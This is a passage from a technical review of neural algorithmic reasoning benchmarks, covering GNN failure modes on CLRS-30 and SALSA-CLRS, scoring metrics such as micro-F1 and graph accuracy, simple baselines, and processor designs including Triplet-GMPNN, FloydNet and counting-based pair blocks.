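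SALSA-CLRS's own baselines have no degree input and use maximum aggregation, yet some of them also flood. Among the training runs that fitted small graphs well, 3 of 7 GIN runs flooded, as did 1 of 10 PGN runs and none of the 8 RecGNN runs. These networks flooded at nearly the same step on sparse mazes and dense chains, which suggests a different cause that the study did not identify. The earliest flood began at step 18. Of the official test sets, only the Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes regularly require that many steps, and one GIN network flooded on 199 of 200 graphs there. On the shallower sets, the search ended before flooding could begin.

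The study covers one algorithm, and its main network is the researchers' own design, so the rate of 6 in 23 does not apply to other networks. Its more general advice is that benchmark designers should check whether any input or aggregated value leaves its training range as graphs grow, and should include deep test graphs, some of them also dense.

### Finding the missing training graphs

Adding dense chains worked because the researchers had already seen where their networks failed. For most algorithms, nobody knows in advance which cases a training set lacks. Mohsenvand tried to find the missing cases automatically for strongly connected components, the groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another along the arrows. Finding these components was one of the tasks on which the network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* performed worst, and Mohsenvand attributes the errors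 to cases that small training graphs rarely contain.

The method runs a committee of saved networks on small graphs, changes the graphs one edge at a time, and keeps those on which the networks give different answers. If the networks all fit the existing training data but give different answers on a new graph, that data does not determine the answer, and at least one network must be wrong. The method then adds the selected graphs and their correct answers to the training set.

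The score on the official test rose from 90.0% to 97.1%, averaged over three training runs. Graphs that Mohsenvand designed by hand for the same purpose gave 98.2%, so the automatic search achieved most of that gain without anyone having to describe the missing cases. But the search can only find cases on which the committee disagrees. If all its members had learned the same shortcut, such as treating every edge between two dense communities as a bridge, they would agree on the wrong answer and the search would miss those cases.

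## How answers are scored

A network usually gives 64 separate answers for a 64-node graph, and a benchmark has to combine thousands of such answers into one number. CLRS-30 uses micro-F1, which gives credit for each correct answer separately. Graph accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of graphs on which every answer is right. On large graphs, the same network can score 99% on micro-F1 and almost 0% on graph accuracy.

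### Micro-F1

An F1 score combines three counts. True positives ($TP$) are items that the network marked correctly, false positives ($FP$) are items that it marked wrongly, and false negatives ($FN$) are items that it should have marked but did not:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

"Micro" means the scorer adds up the counts for all classes before applying the formula, instead of scoring each class separately and averaging the results.

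For a pointer, each candidate node is a class. A wrong pointer is a false positive for the node it names and a false negative for the node it should have named. With $C$ correct and $W$ wrong pointers, the score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + W + W} = \frac{C}{C + W},$$

which is simply node accuracy. In the four-node Bellman-Ford example, the correct predecessors of $s$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $s$, $s$, $a$ and $b$. A network that names $s$ as the predecessor of $b$ and gets the rest right scores 6/8, or 75%.

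Yes-or-no outputs are harder to score because one answer is often rare. Suppose 4 of 64 nodes are articulation points. A network that answers "no" everywhere has a node accuracy of 94%, and so does one that finds two of the four and wrongly marks two other nodes. With "yes" as the positive class, their F1 scores are 0% and 50%. For this reason, Minder and colleagues prefer F1 for independent sets. On Erdős-Rényi graphs of 1,600 nodes, their GIN network had a node accuracy of 80.8% on that task but an F1 score of 41.1%.

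### Graph accuracy

If each of $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the whole graph is right with probability $p^n$:

| Node accuracy | 16 nodes | 64 nodes | 160 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 85% | 20% |
| 99% | 85% | 53% | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 95% | 44% | 4% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

To get half of all 1,600-node graphs completely right, a network would need a node accuracy of about 99.96%.

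Real errors are not independent. The next table applies the same formula to the node accuracy of the PGN that Minder and colleagues trained without hints, and compares the result with the graph accuracy they measured on Erdős-Rényi graphs:

| Task and size | Node accuracy | Graph accuracy if errors were independent | Measured graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 160 nodes | 99.5% | 45% | 54.9% |
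| Dijkstra, 80 nodes | 98.6% | 32% | 37.8% |
| Dijkstra, 160 nodes | 97.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Prim, 16 nodes | 97.3% | 65% | 79.2% |
| Prim, 80 nodes | 89.1% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Measured graph accuracy is higher than independent errors would produce because errors cluster, with many in some graphs and none in others. Part of the difference comes from averaging over five training runs, since the better runs contribute most of the perfect graphs. Averaging cannot explain the result for Prim with 80 nodes. If errors were independent, a graph accuracy of 2% would require a node accuracy of about 95%, but the mean was 89.1%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 1.6 points.

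Errors cluster partly because nodes use each other's results. If a network overestimates the distance to one node, every node whose shortest path runs through it may also get a wrong distance. Premature floods are an extreme case because they affect nearly all the remaining nodes at once.

Node accuracy also doesn't measure how much damage an error does. In the four-node example, suppose the network predicts $b$ instead of $s$ as the predecessor of $a$. Nodes $a$ and $b$ then point to each other, and no route leads back to the source from $a$, $b$ or $c$. If the network's only mistake is instead at $c$, the routes to $a$ and $b$ are still correct. Both answers score 75%. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* criticises node accuracy for this reason, noting that one wrong predecessor could make every path infinitely long.

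For two networks whose code was unavailable, the same paper estimated graph accuracy as $p^n$, where $p$ is the node accuracy and $n$ is the number of nodes. The estimate for Hint-ReLIC on breadth-first search is 52.6%, which corresponds to a node accuracy of 99% on 64 nodes. Because errors tend to cluster, these estimates are probably too low.

### What a simple rule would score

Whether a node accuracy of 60% is good depends on what a much simpler method would score. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi calculated such reference scores for breadth-first search before looking at any network's results. One of their rules does no searching and marks every node as reached at the first step. It then correctly assigns the source as the predecessor of the source's neighbours. For every other node, it picks the lowest-numbered neighbour, which is sometimes right by luck.

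This rule gets 61% of the nodes right on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 16 nodes and 26% on those of 800. On Delaunay graphs of 800 nodes it gets 27%, so the PGN's 40% on Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes is probably not far above what a network could get without searching. The rule does worse on graph accuracy, solving at most 5% of the 16-node graphs and none of the larger ones.

On the dense graphs of CLRS-30, the same rule does much better. With 64 nodes and an edge probability of 0.5, about half of the nodes are neighbours of the source and get the right predecessor. For each of the others, the lowest-numbered neighbour is also a neighbour of the source half the time, and in those cases it is the recorded answer. The rule is therefore right for about 75% of the nodes.

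The 2022 experiments of Veličković and colleagues included a network that can serve as another reference. In their Deep Sets design, each node's only neighbour is itself, so the processor passes no messages between nodes. Its scores on the official test, in percent, are surprisingly close to those of the message-passing network on some tasks:

| Task | Deep Sets | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.6 | 99.9 |
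| Task scheduling | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Bellman-Ford | 51.3 | 92.0 |
| Dijkstra | 36.1 | 91.5 |
| Prim | 12.2 | 69.1 |
| Insertion sort | 41.0 | 19.8 |
| Mean of all thirty | 43.4 | 51.0 |

How can a network without messages carry out a breadth-first search? The position feature and the source mark do not determine the answer, so information about the edges must enter somewhere outside the processor. The likely place is the decoder, which scores every pair of nodes to predict a pointer. If the score for naming $j$ as the predecessor of $i$ also depends on whether an edge joins them, the decoder can do the search in two steps:

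1. Every node with an edge to the source names the source as its predecessor.
2. The predicted hints return as inputs, so these nodes now count as reached. Every other node names the reached node with the smallest position among its neighbours.

Two steps are enough because almost no node in these test graphs is more than two hops from the source. This explanation is an inference from the design and the score, but the second step seems necessary, since the rule scores only about 75% without it.

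Bellman-Ford is harder to do this way because each update needs the neighbours' current distances. A pointer identifies which neighbour was best but does not include that neighbour's distance, and the Deep Sets processor cannot retrieve it.

A score near 100% on the official breadth-first test is no evidence that a processor can spread information through a graph. The gain from message passing over Deep Sets is more informative. It was about one point for breadth-first search, 41 for Bellman-Ford and 55 for Dijkstra, and averaged less than eight points over all thirty algorithms.

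### Several correct answers

Breadth-first search also has many correct answers. In a 64-node CLRS-30 graph with an edge probability of 0.5, each node two hops from the source has about 15 valid predecessors on average. The benchmark accepts only the one with the smallest position. A network that chose randomly among valid predecessors would always produce a correct tree, but its node accuracy would be about 54% and its graph accuracy practically zero. The rule that declares every node reached at once scores 75%, although many of its paths are longer than necessary.

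It is less clear how often this matters for weighted graphs. If edge weights are random real numbers, two different paths almost never have exactly the same length, and *Tackling GNARLy Problems* treats the answers to Bellman-Ford and Prim as unique. But Kujawa and colleagues drew five solutions for each of their 64-node Bellman-Ford graphs and found that nearly all were different and valid. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the weights differed between the two studies, for instance because rounding had created ties.

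Kujawa and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary CLRS network would find other solutions if they renumbered the nodes and ran it again. On 16-node Bellman-Ford graphs, 99% of the answers were distinct, but none were correct. Renumbering should not invalidate a shortest path, so the network evidently used the position feature for more than breaking ties.

*Tackling GNARLy Problems* changes the task and the scoring. Its framework, GNARL, treats an algorithm as a sequence of choices. In depth-first search, for example, the network chooses a node and then one of its neighbours, and ordinary code records the first node as the predecessor of the second. The code limits the network to permitted choices, so a predecessor is always a real neighbour.

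The paper distinguishes validity from correctness. A valid solution satisfies the problem's basic constraints, such as visiting every city exactly once in a round trip. A correct solution is one the algorithm could have produced under some numbering of the nodes. GNARL guarantees validity wherever it can be defined for the problem, so the score measures correctness. During training, the network receives no position feature, and all choices the algorithm might make under different numberings count as equally good.

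The share of 64-node graphs with a correct solution, averaged over five training runs, was:

| Task | Standard message-passing network | GNARL |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first search | 24.2% | 100.0% |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4% | 93.6% |
| Prim | 2.6% | 59.0% |

The last two rows favour GNARL because its runs on these tasks end as soon as they reach a correct solution. The network gets credit even if it would have gone on to spoil its answer, and in practice nobody could stop it at the right moment without being able to recognise a correct answer. GNARL's code also updates the solution after each choice, so its network has less to compute than a standard one.

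When the researchers sampled from GNARL's choices instead of always taking the most probable one, 100 breadth-first runs on one graph gave 100 different correct trees. For depth-first search, 96.9% of the sampled trees were correct, and all were different. Scoring against a single recorded answer would have marked at most one tree correct in each case.

### Few runs and unlike tasks

The official test has only 32 graphs for most tasks. They contain 2,048 nodes in total, but errors on the same graph are related, so the nodes provide less information than 2,048 independent samples would. Graph accuracy on 32 graphs can change only in steps of about three percentage points. If a network's true graph accuracy is 50%, the standard error from the choice of graphs alone is almost nine points.

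Scores also vary between training runs. Veličković and colleagues trained each network three times, and on Jarvis' march the message-passing network scored 34.9% with a standard deviation of 12.4 points. All three runs used the same test graphs, so the standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from drawing new ones.

A mean can also hide very different outcomes between runs. On 16-node depth-first search, the PGN of Minder and colleagues averaged 18.4% graph accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37.7 points. One run must therefore have solved roughly 85% of the graphs, and the other four almost none.

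To compare designs, Veličković and colleagues counted wins, ties and losses. Network $X$ outperforms network $Y$ on a task if

$$\mu_X - \sigma_X > \mu_Y,$$

where $\mu$ is a network's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over the training runs. A network wins a task if it outperforms all the others and loses if any other network outperforms it. In all other cases it ties. On Bellman-Ford, the PGN scored 92.99% with a deviation of 0.34, and the message-passing network scored 92.01%. Since 92.65 is greater than 92.01, the PGN wins.

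This rule is less sensitive to extreme scores than an average, but it ignores how large the difference is and how much the rival's scores vary. The message-passing network wins naïve string matching with a score of 3.9%, although guessing one of the 64 nodes at random would be right 1.6% of the time. The memory network, which treats edges as stored memories, wins only on four sorting algorithms. These all require identical outputs, so the rule counts what amounts to one success four times.

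Averages have a similar problem. The 2022 paper reports two for each design, one over all thirty algorithms and one over the averages of the eight families. The message-passing network scores 51.0% by the first method and 45.0% by the second, while the PGN scores 52.3% and 50.8%. Most of the PGN's larger lead in the second average comes from maximum subarray, where it scored 65.2% and the message-passing network 20.3%. Maximum subarray is the only algorithm in its family, so it counts for an eighth of that average. Over the other 29 algorithms, the message-passing network would be slightly ahead, at 52.1% to 51.9%.

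### The exact-timing radius

Researchers can also design a score for one particular failure. The exact-timing radius, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi introduced to detect premature floods, measures how far from the source a breadth-first search stays correct. Let $a_k$ be the share of nodes at distance $k$ that the network marks as reached at exactly step $k$, over all the graphs in a test set. The radius is

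$$R = \max\{d : a_k \ge 0.95 \text{ for every } k \le d\}.$$

One network worked correctly on a long chain of clusters until step 16, but by step 17 it had marked every node as reached. Its radius on such chains is therefore about 16, however many clusters follow. A correct network's radius grows with the length of the chain.

Node accuracy does not show where the search went wrong. If the network floods the graph and marks a node too early, it may still pick the right predecessor by choosing the node's lowest-numbered neighbour, and node accuracy counts that answer as correct.

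The radius cannot exceed the depth of the test graphs, so it is informative only on deep graphs. Measuring it also requires an algorithm with a known correct step for each node and a network that outputs the step at which it reaches each one. The 95% threshold allows a few errors at every distance, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also report graph accuracy.

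## What different network designs scored

The CLRS library builds the encoders, decoders and losses from each algorithm's spec, so testing a new design usually requires writing only a new processor. If the data and training procedure stay the same, any difference in scores comes from the processor. Veličković and colleagues compared five designs this way in 2022. Later designs raised the average score at 64 nodes from about 52% to about 97%, but their designers also changed the training data and often the use of hints, so only part of the rise comes from the processor.

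### The processors of 2022

One of the five designs was Deep Sets, which passes no messages. The other four pass messages in different ways.

In the full message-passing network, every node receives a message from every other node. Each message depends on the two nodes' vectors and a vector for the pair, and the receiver keeps the entrywise maximum of its incoming messages.

The attention network also connects all nodes, but a message contains only the sender's vector. The network computes a weight for each sender, and the receiver takes the weighted mean.

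The pointer graph network (PGN) uses the same kind of message as the full network but sends it only along the edges of the input graph and the pointers in the current hints. In a sorting task, for example, an item receives messages from the items that the pointers link to it, not from the whole list.

The memory network stores the vectors of edges as memories, which the nodes then query.

The next table gives each network's score on 16 nodes, the training size, followed by its score on 64 nodes, in percent:

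| Task | Attention | Full message passing | PGN | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 99.2 → 58.0 | 99.7 → 91.5 | 99.3 → 83.5 | 67.4 → 22.5 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 87.3 → 16.7 | 89.1 → 26.7 | 88.7 → 28.8 | 31.3 → 14.2 |
| Depth-first search | 99.2 → 11.8 | 100.0 → 6.5 | 100.0 → 8.7 | 47.7 → 13.4 |
| Binary search | 95.7 → 23.5 | 94.2 → 36.8 | 94.2 → 77.0 | 20.3 → 14.4 |
| Graham scan | 97.9 → 77.9 | 98.5 → 91.0 | 89.1 → 56.9 | 53.5 → 40.6 |
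| Quicksort | 93.0 → 7.6 | 95.7 → 11.3 | 54.3 → 6.2 | 93.2 → 73.1 |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 99.8 → 3.0 | 99.9 → 2.5 | 94.1 → 2.0 | 9.7 → 1.8 |
| Mean of all thirty | 95.7 → 44.7 | 96.6 → 51.0 | 89.5 → 52.3 | 57.9 → 38.0 |

The full message-passing network scored above 90% on 27 of the 30 tasks at the training size, but on only six at 64 nodes. Its score on Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching fell from almost 100% to 2.5%, barely better than picking one of the 64 characters at random.

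The PGN did worse than the full network on small inputs and slightly better on large ones. Veličković and colleagues suspect that the full network's extra flexibility lets it fit peculiarities of the training inputs, such as their size. Restricting the messages helps on binary search but hurts on the Graham scan, which finds the outline of a set of points and has to compare points that no pointer connects.

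On Dijkstra's algorithm, attention networks score almost the same as message-passing networks at 16 nodes but fall behind on the test graphs, where each node has four times as many neighbours. This is probably because attention takes a weighted mean, which includes a little of every neighbour, while the maximum used in message passing can exclude all but the best one.

Scores on Floyd-Warshall are low for a different reason. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths from one source, so each node needs only one distance and one pointer. Floyd-Warshall finds them between all pairs, which takes 4,096 pointers for 64 nodes. All of these networks carry one fixed-size vector per node from step to step, which would have to hold that node's distances to every other node. Only the predicted hints, which are fed back into the network, have a separate value for each pair.

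On depth-first search, the full message-passing network fell from 100% to 6.5%. Veličković and colleagues attribute such failures to long runs, in which many steps depend on one another. All four networks received the evenly spaced position feature, which Mahdavi and colleagues later found causes errors on this task.

### Gates and triples

Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues introduced Triplet-GMPNN (triplet gated message-passing neural network), which adds two parts to the full message-passing design.

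The first is a gate that lets a node keep its old vector. If $\tilde h_i^{(t)}$ is the vector that ordinary message passing would produce for node $i$, the new vector is

$$h_i^{(t)} = g_i \odot \tilde h_i^{(t)} + (1 - g_i) \odot h_i^{(t-1)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the network computes the gate $g_i$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the node's vector and its incoming message. With a gate near 0 the node hardly changes. In most algorithms only a few nodes change at each step, so a node in a long run has to preserve its information many times for every time it updates it. Ibarz and colleagues set the gates to start out nearly closed.

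The second part computes messages over triples of nodes. For each pair $(i, j)$, the network goes through every third node $k$:

$$h_{ij} = \phi\Big(\max_k\ \psi\big(h_i, h_j, h_k, e_{ij}, e_{ik}, e_{kj}\big)\Big).$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the encoded information about the pair, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are small learned functions. For shortest paths, $\psi$ could score the route from $i$ to $j$ through $k$, and the maximum would then pick the best route. The decoder uses the resulting pair vectors to predict hints and outputs that belong to pairs.

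Triplet-GMPNN averaged 80.0% on the thirty tasks, nearly 28 points above the PGN. Not all of the gain comes from the new processor, because Ibarz and colleagues also changed the training, for example by using fresh samples, and gave the sorting tasks a decoder that favours valid orderings. Mahdavi and colleagues gained about eight points from a larger training set alone.

Ibarz and colleagues then trained a single processor on all thirty tasks at once, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. It was about as accurate as thirty specialised networks, so one set of processor weights can support sorting, path-finding and string matching.

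In 2024, Xu and Veličković changed only the aggregation, replacing the maximum with an LSTM that reads the messages one at a time in the order of the nodes. This gives up the principle that aggregation should not depend on order, but a list does have an order, and many CLRS inputs are lists. The comparison in *FloydNet* includes both networks:

| Task, 64 nodes | Triplet-GMPNN | Recurrent aggregation |
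|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Heapsort | 49.1 | 93.1 |
| Quickselect | 0.5 | 87.1 |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 48.5 | 27.5 |
| Matrix chain multiplication | 91.7 | 25.1 |
| Articulation points | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Mean of all thirty | 80.0 | 75.8 |

The averages differ by only four points, but the scores differ by 87 points on quickselect and 67 on matrix chains. The average is therefore a poor guide for choosing between these designs for a particular task. Both networks still did poorly on Floyd-Warshall. Triplet-GMPNN computes pair vectors but does not carry them to the next step, so most of the information it keeps between steps is still stored on the nodes.

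### A vector for every pair

Yu, Zeng and Ye of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence first posted FloydNet in January 2026 and later revised it. The network stores its memory as a state $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of nodes. It updates these states with pivotal attention, named after the pivot, a third node $j$ where one relation ends and the next begins.

To update the pair $(i, k)$, the network builds one candidate for each pivot $j$ out of the states of $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$. Each candidate has a key, which determines how much it counts, and a value, which is the information it contributes:

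$$\kappa_{ijk} = A\,R_{ij} + B\,R_{jk}, \qquad \nu_{ijk} = C\,R_{ij} + D\,R_{jk}.$$

The matrices $A$ to $D$ are learned and the same for all pairs. The network compares each key with a query $q_{ik}$ computed from the pair's current state, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{e^{\,q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ijk}/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{p} e^{\,q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ipk}/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\,\nu_{ijk},$$

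where $d$ is the length of the query. It then adds a linear transform of $o_{ik}$ to the old state, and a small network processes each pair separately. In practice, several sets of these matrices work side by side.

The Floyd-Warshall algorithm has the same structure. It keeps a distance $D_{ik}$ for every pair and improves it through a pivot:

$$D_{ik} \leftarrow \min\big(D_{ik},\ D_{ij} + D_{jk}\big).$$

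In the four-node graph used for Bellman-Ford, the edge from $s$ to $b$ has weight 0.9. Using $a$ as the pivot reduces the distance from $s$ to $b$ to $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. Using $b$ as the pivot then gives a distance from $s$ to $c$ of $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$.

Floyd-Warshall goes through the pivots one at a time, while pivotal attention considers all of them in every layer. If each layer computed the sum and the minimum exactly, the first would find the distance of 0.5 from $s$ to $b$, but it would still use the old $s$-to-$b$ distance of 0.9 to reach $c$ and get 1.3. The second layer would correct the distance from $s$ to $c$ to 0.9. Each layer can join two routes found by the layer before, so $L$ layers can cover paths of up to $2^L$ edges. Bellman-Ford needs three rounds for the same graph.

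The network learns how to combine two pair states and how to weight the pivots, so it isn't limited to computing sums and minima. It can use the same operation for dynamic programming tables or for relations between points in the plane.

Each layer goes through every pivot for every pair of nodes, so the number of computations grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A layer forms 4,096 candidates for 16 nodes, 262,144 for 64, and about 4.1 billion for the 1,600-node graphs of SALSA-CLRS. A straightforward implementation also has to store all the candidates. A specialised one avoids this, and at 256 nodes the straightforward version took 61.5 times as long and needed 31.6 times as much memory. The specialised version still does a cubic number of computations, which *FloydNet* names as the design's main limitation.

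### What the 96.64% average contains

FloydNet's published average on CLRS-30 is 96.64%, but ten of the thirty scores come from runs with hints. Without hints on any task, the average is 94.81%. Depth-first search accounts for almost half of the difference, since its score falls from 100% to 75.1%.

The number of steps may explain much of this drop. With hints, FloydNet applies an eight-layer processor once per recorded step, so a longer search gets more computation. The versions without hints have 32 to 80 layers, whatever the size of the graph. In depth-first search, each move depends on the moves before it, so a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few to finish a long search.

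The training data made a larger difference than the hints. With the same settings but only the benchmark's fixed training set, FloydNet averaged 90.13%. Unlimited fresh samples raised the average by 6.5 points and the Knuth-Morris-Pratt score from 27% to 99%. FloydNet's low score on that task was therefore due mainly to a shortage of examples, although poor results there had looked like a weakness of the processors.

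Even with the fixed training set, FloydNet scored ten points higher than Triplet-GMPNN did with fresh samples. But FloydNet is also far larger. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has about 20 million with 8 layers and 144 million with 64. The Edge Transformer, which also has pair states, averaged only 80.1% in *FloydNet*'s comparison. Pair states alone were therefore not enough for a high score, though the published averages do not show whether the difference comes from the form of the attention, the depth or the training.

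### Keeping the best candidate and comparing counts

Mohsenvand started in November 2026 from the same arrangement of pairs and pivots and changed how the network combines the candidates. Attention weights, as FloydNet uses them, become less decisive as the number of candidates grows. If one candidate's score exceeds all the others by 4, its weight among $n$ candidates is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-4}}.$$

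This is 78% for 16 candidates, 46% for 64 and 5% for 1,000. A network could compensate by learning larger differences between scores, but training on 16 nodes does little to make them large enough for 1,000.

Dividing all scores by a number called the temperature makes the weights sharper or flatter. As the temperature approaches zero, only the best score and the number of candidates that share it matter. The title *Attention at Absolute Zero* refers to this limit. Lowering the temperature to zero removes the dilution, but it doesn't help if small errors in the learned scores put the wrong candidate first. The new layer therefore counts the candidates that pass a test and compares the counts, instead of relying on finely graded scores.

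For a pair $(i, j)$, the layer applies one learned yes-or-no test to $(i, k)$ and another to $(k, j)$, for every third item $k$. It then counts the items that pass both:

$$N(i,j) = \sum_k A(i,k)\,B(k,j).$$

The layer computes many such counts, pairs them up, and passes on only two bits per pair, one for whether the first count is larger and one for whether the two are equal.

For example, this can give an exact answer when sorting the list $[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]$. If $i$ is the item 4, each smaller item $j$ is a possible predecessor, and the tests can admit every $k$ strictly between $j$ and 4. The count is then 2 for $j = 1$ (the items 2 and 3), 1 for $j = 2$, and 0 for $j = 3$. If the second count is always zero, the "equal" bit is on only for 3, the correct predecessor. The same tests work for a list of any length. They were chosen by hand for this example, and a trained network may find others.

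A yes-or-no test is difficult to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the answer. Mohsenvand's training procedure computes the answer with the exact test but replaces the test with a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the weights.

The design comes in two versions, a general block and a cold block. The general block uses counts in half of its channels and keeps the strength of the best candidate as a real number in the other half. It also receives the input's numbers directly and carries its pair states from one pass to the next. The cold block compares the input's numbers exactly and carries no real-valued states between passes. It rebuilds its states in every pass from the input and the bits found so far, so small errors cannot accumulate.

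Both versions apply the same weights repeatedly, and neither trains on hints. The general block has about 147,000 weights. With its encoder and decoder, it has fewer than 200,000, which is less than a hundredth of the number in the smallest FloydNet.

### From 94.77% to 97.98%

Trained separately for each task, the general block averaged 97.04% over three runs. The next table compares it with FloydNet on tasks where the scores differ or remain below 90%, all in percent and on 64 nodes:

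| Task | FloydNet, published | FloydNet, no hints | General block, one per task | General block, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 79.6 |
| Quickselect | 80.3 | 80.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Binary search | 94.5 | 94.5 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Matrix chain multiplication | 91.5 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 96.2 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Task scheduling | 91.1 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 99.1 |
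| Maximum subarray | 86.2 | 80.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| Optimal search tree | 82.9 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Mean of all thirty | 96.64 | 94.81 | 97.04 | 97.20 |

The general block's lead over FloydNet's published average is small and depends on a few tasks. It won on 10 tasks, tied on 7 and lost on 13. Its advantage on quickselect and its disadvantage on depth-first search are each larger than most of the other differences combined. FloydNet without hints is a fairer comparison, because the general block trains on answers alone. Against that version, the general block led by 2.2 points, with 13 wins, 7 ties and 10 losses.

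A single block for all thirty tasks averaged 97.20%, slightly more than one block per task. But for this version Mohsenvand had divided the deadlines in task scheduling by the number of tasks, and had run depth-first search for as many passes as the graph has nodes instead of eight. The first shared block, without these changes, averaged 96.87%. The result therefore supports Ibarz and colleagues' conclusion that one network can learn all thirty tasks with little loss, but it doesn't show that learning them together helps.

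The highest of these averages, 97.98%, comes from choosing either the cold block or the general block for each task. On 12 tasks, such as sorting and depth-first search, the input's numbers affect the answer only through comparisons, so the cold block should suit them. The other 18 use the general block. Two of the 12, quickselect and task scheduling, also use the general block in this figure because the cold block did not have three runs on their standard inputs. Almost all of the gain over 97.04% comes from depth-first search, where the cold block got every pointer right.

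Mohsenvand wrote down a setting for each task before seeing results, and those first settings averaged only 94.77%. Quickselect explains most of the gap. Its first version scored 32% in one run and 0% in another, because networks that fitted the five training sizes made errors at the sizes in between. The settings for depth-first search, strongly connected components and topological sorting also changed after their first results. The 97.98% is therefore evidence of what the design can do after a researcher has found and corrected its failures, but not of what it would score on thirty new algorithms.

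The 97.04% is less affected by such choices because all tasks used the same configuration. But that configuration was the last in a series of designs that Mohsenvand scored on the official test inputs. On newly drawn inputs of the same size, the shared block averaged 97.06%, close to its official 97.20%, so it had not merely adapted to the particular test graphs.

Mohsenvand replaced the vector for every pair with a vector for every item and kept the counting and comparing, which isolates the effect of pair states better than a comparison between papers can. The average fell from 98.4% to 76.8%. (The higher figure includes six path and tree tasks on which the cold block updates route lengths by a fixed rule.) On 12 tasks, including all four sorting algorithms, breadth-first search and Dijkstra, the change lowered scores by less than half a point. On the other 18, which include Floyd-Warshall,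 depth-first search, spanning trees, dynamic programming and string matching, the average fell from 97.4% to 61.3%. The experiment used a single training run and counted ties as errors, but a gap of 36 points is much too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

### Differences the official test does not show

The two versions of the block score almost the same on the official Bellman-Ford test, where the longest shortest path in a graph has four to seven edges, but very differently on deeper graphs. Mohsenvand ran three trained copies of each on a map of 250 towns whose farthest town is 63 roads from the source. All three cold blocks predicted every predecessor correctly. With the same number of passes, the general blocks got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 right, and all their errors were for towns at least 27 roads from the source.

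Part of this advantage is built in, because for shortest paths the cold block adds up route lengths by a fixed rule and learns only which middle nodes to use. Mohsenvand therefore leaves these scores out of the 97.98% average. The experiment does show that a block can score 99.67%, as the general block did on Bellman-Ford, and still fail on most of a deep graph.

Another test changed the input numbers without changing the right answers, for example by squaring or rescaling them in ways that preserve the comparisons that matter. None of the cold blocks' 5.3 million answers changed, but the general block changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman-Ford. It had learned something about the numbers' usual size, which the algorithm does not need.

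### The errors that remain

The general block scores lowest on depth-first search, at 73%, and makes more errors deeper in the search. At the depths it saw in training, the correct predecessor's score is about 15 higher than any other node's. At greater depths this margin falls to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the answer is wrong whenever the margin is negative. Mohsenvand raised the block's score to 86.8% by using more passes, 8 to 32 in training and 64 on the test.

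Rebuilding the states from bits in every pass brought the score to 100% on graphs of 64 nodes, but the network still made some errors on 128. The remaining cause of error was the position feature, which the network still received as a number. Once the network received positions only through comparisons, it made no errors on the test graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

Even a perfect network of this kind probably needs more passes as the graph grows. Depth-first search in a prescribed order is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If they are right, a number of passes that grows only like a power of $\log n$ cannot be enough for every graph, because each pass of the block is itself a fast parallel computation. This fits the weak results of FloydNet without hints,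 although a theorem about arbitrarily large graphs does not show what 80 layers can do for 64 nodes.

In task scheduling, each task has a deadline, and the network has to decide which tasks to schedule. The general block had learned to schedule any task with a large deadline, which was correct for every training input but not for larger inputs. Dividing the deadlines by the number of tasks raised its score from 89.0% to 99.3%. The obstacle had been the scale of the deadlines, not the processor or the number of training samples.

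The cold block fails at string matching, but the general block scores above 99% on both string tasks. To match a pattern, an algorithm has to store how many characters have matched so far. The cold block can record that one count is larger than another, but it cannot carry the count itself to the next pass. When Mohsenvand supplied the count through a fixed program, all six trained networks gave exact answers, which supports this explanation.

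Detecting whether two segments intersect requires more than comparing coordinates. The segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(4, 10)$ crosses the one from $(1, 2.8)$ to $(3, 5)$. If 2.8 becomes 2.2, the segments no longer cross, but the coordinates stay in the same order, so a network that only compares them cannot tell the two cases apart. The usual method multiplies differences of coordinates to find which side of a line a point is on. The general block, which receives the coordinates as numbers, scored 99.3%. The cold block stayed near chance, at 44.3%, even when Mohsenvand gave it a product of two coordinates. This failure has no known fix.

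Optimal search trees are a problem for all the designs. The task is to arrange keys in a tree so that frequent searches are short. Let $p_j$ be the probability of a search for key $j$, and $q_j$ the probability of a search that falls between keys $j$ and $j+1$. The textbook solution fills in two tables, one for the total probability $w$ of each stretch of keys and one for its lowest search cost $e$:

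$$w(i,j) = w(i,j-1) + p_j + q_j,$$
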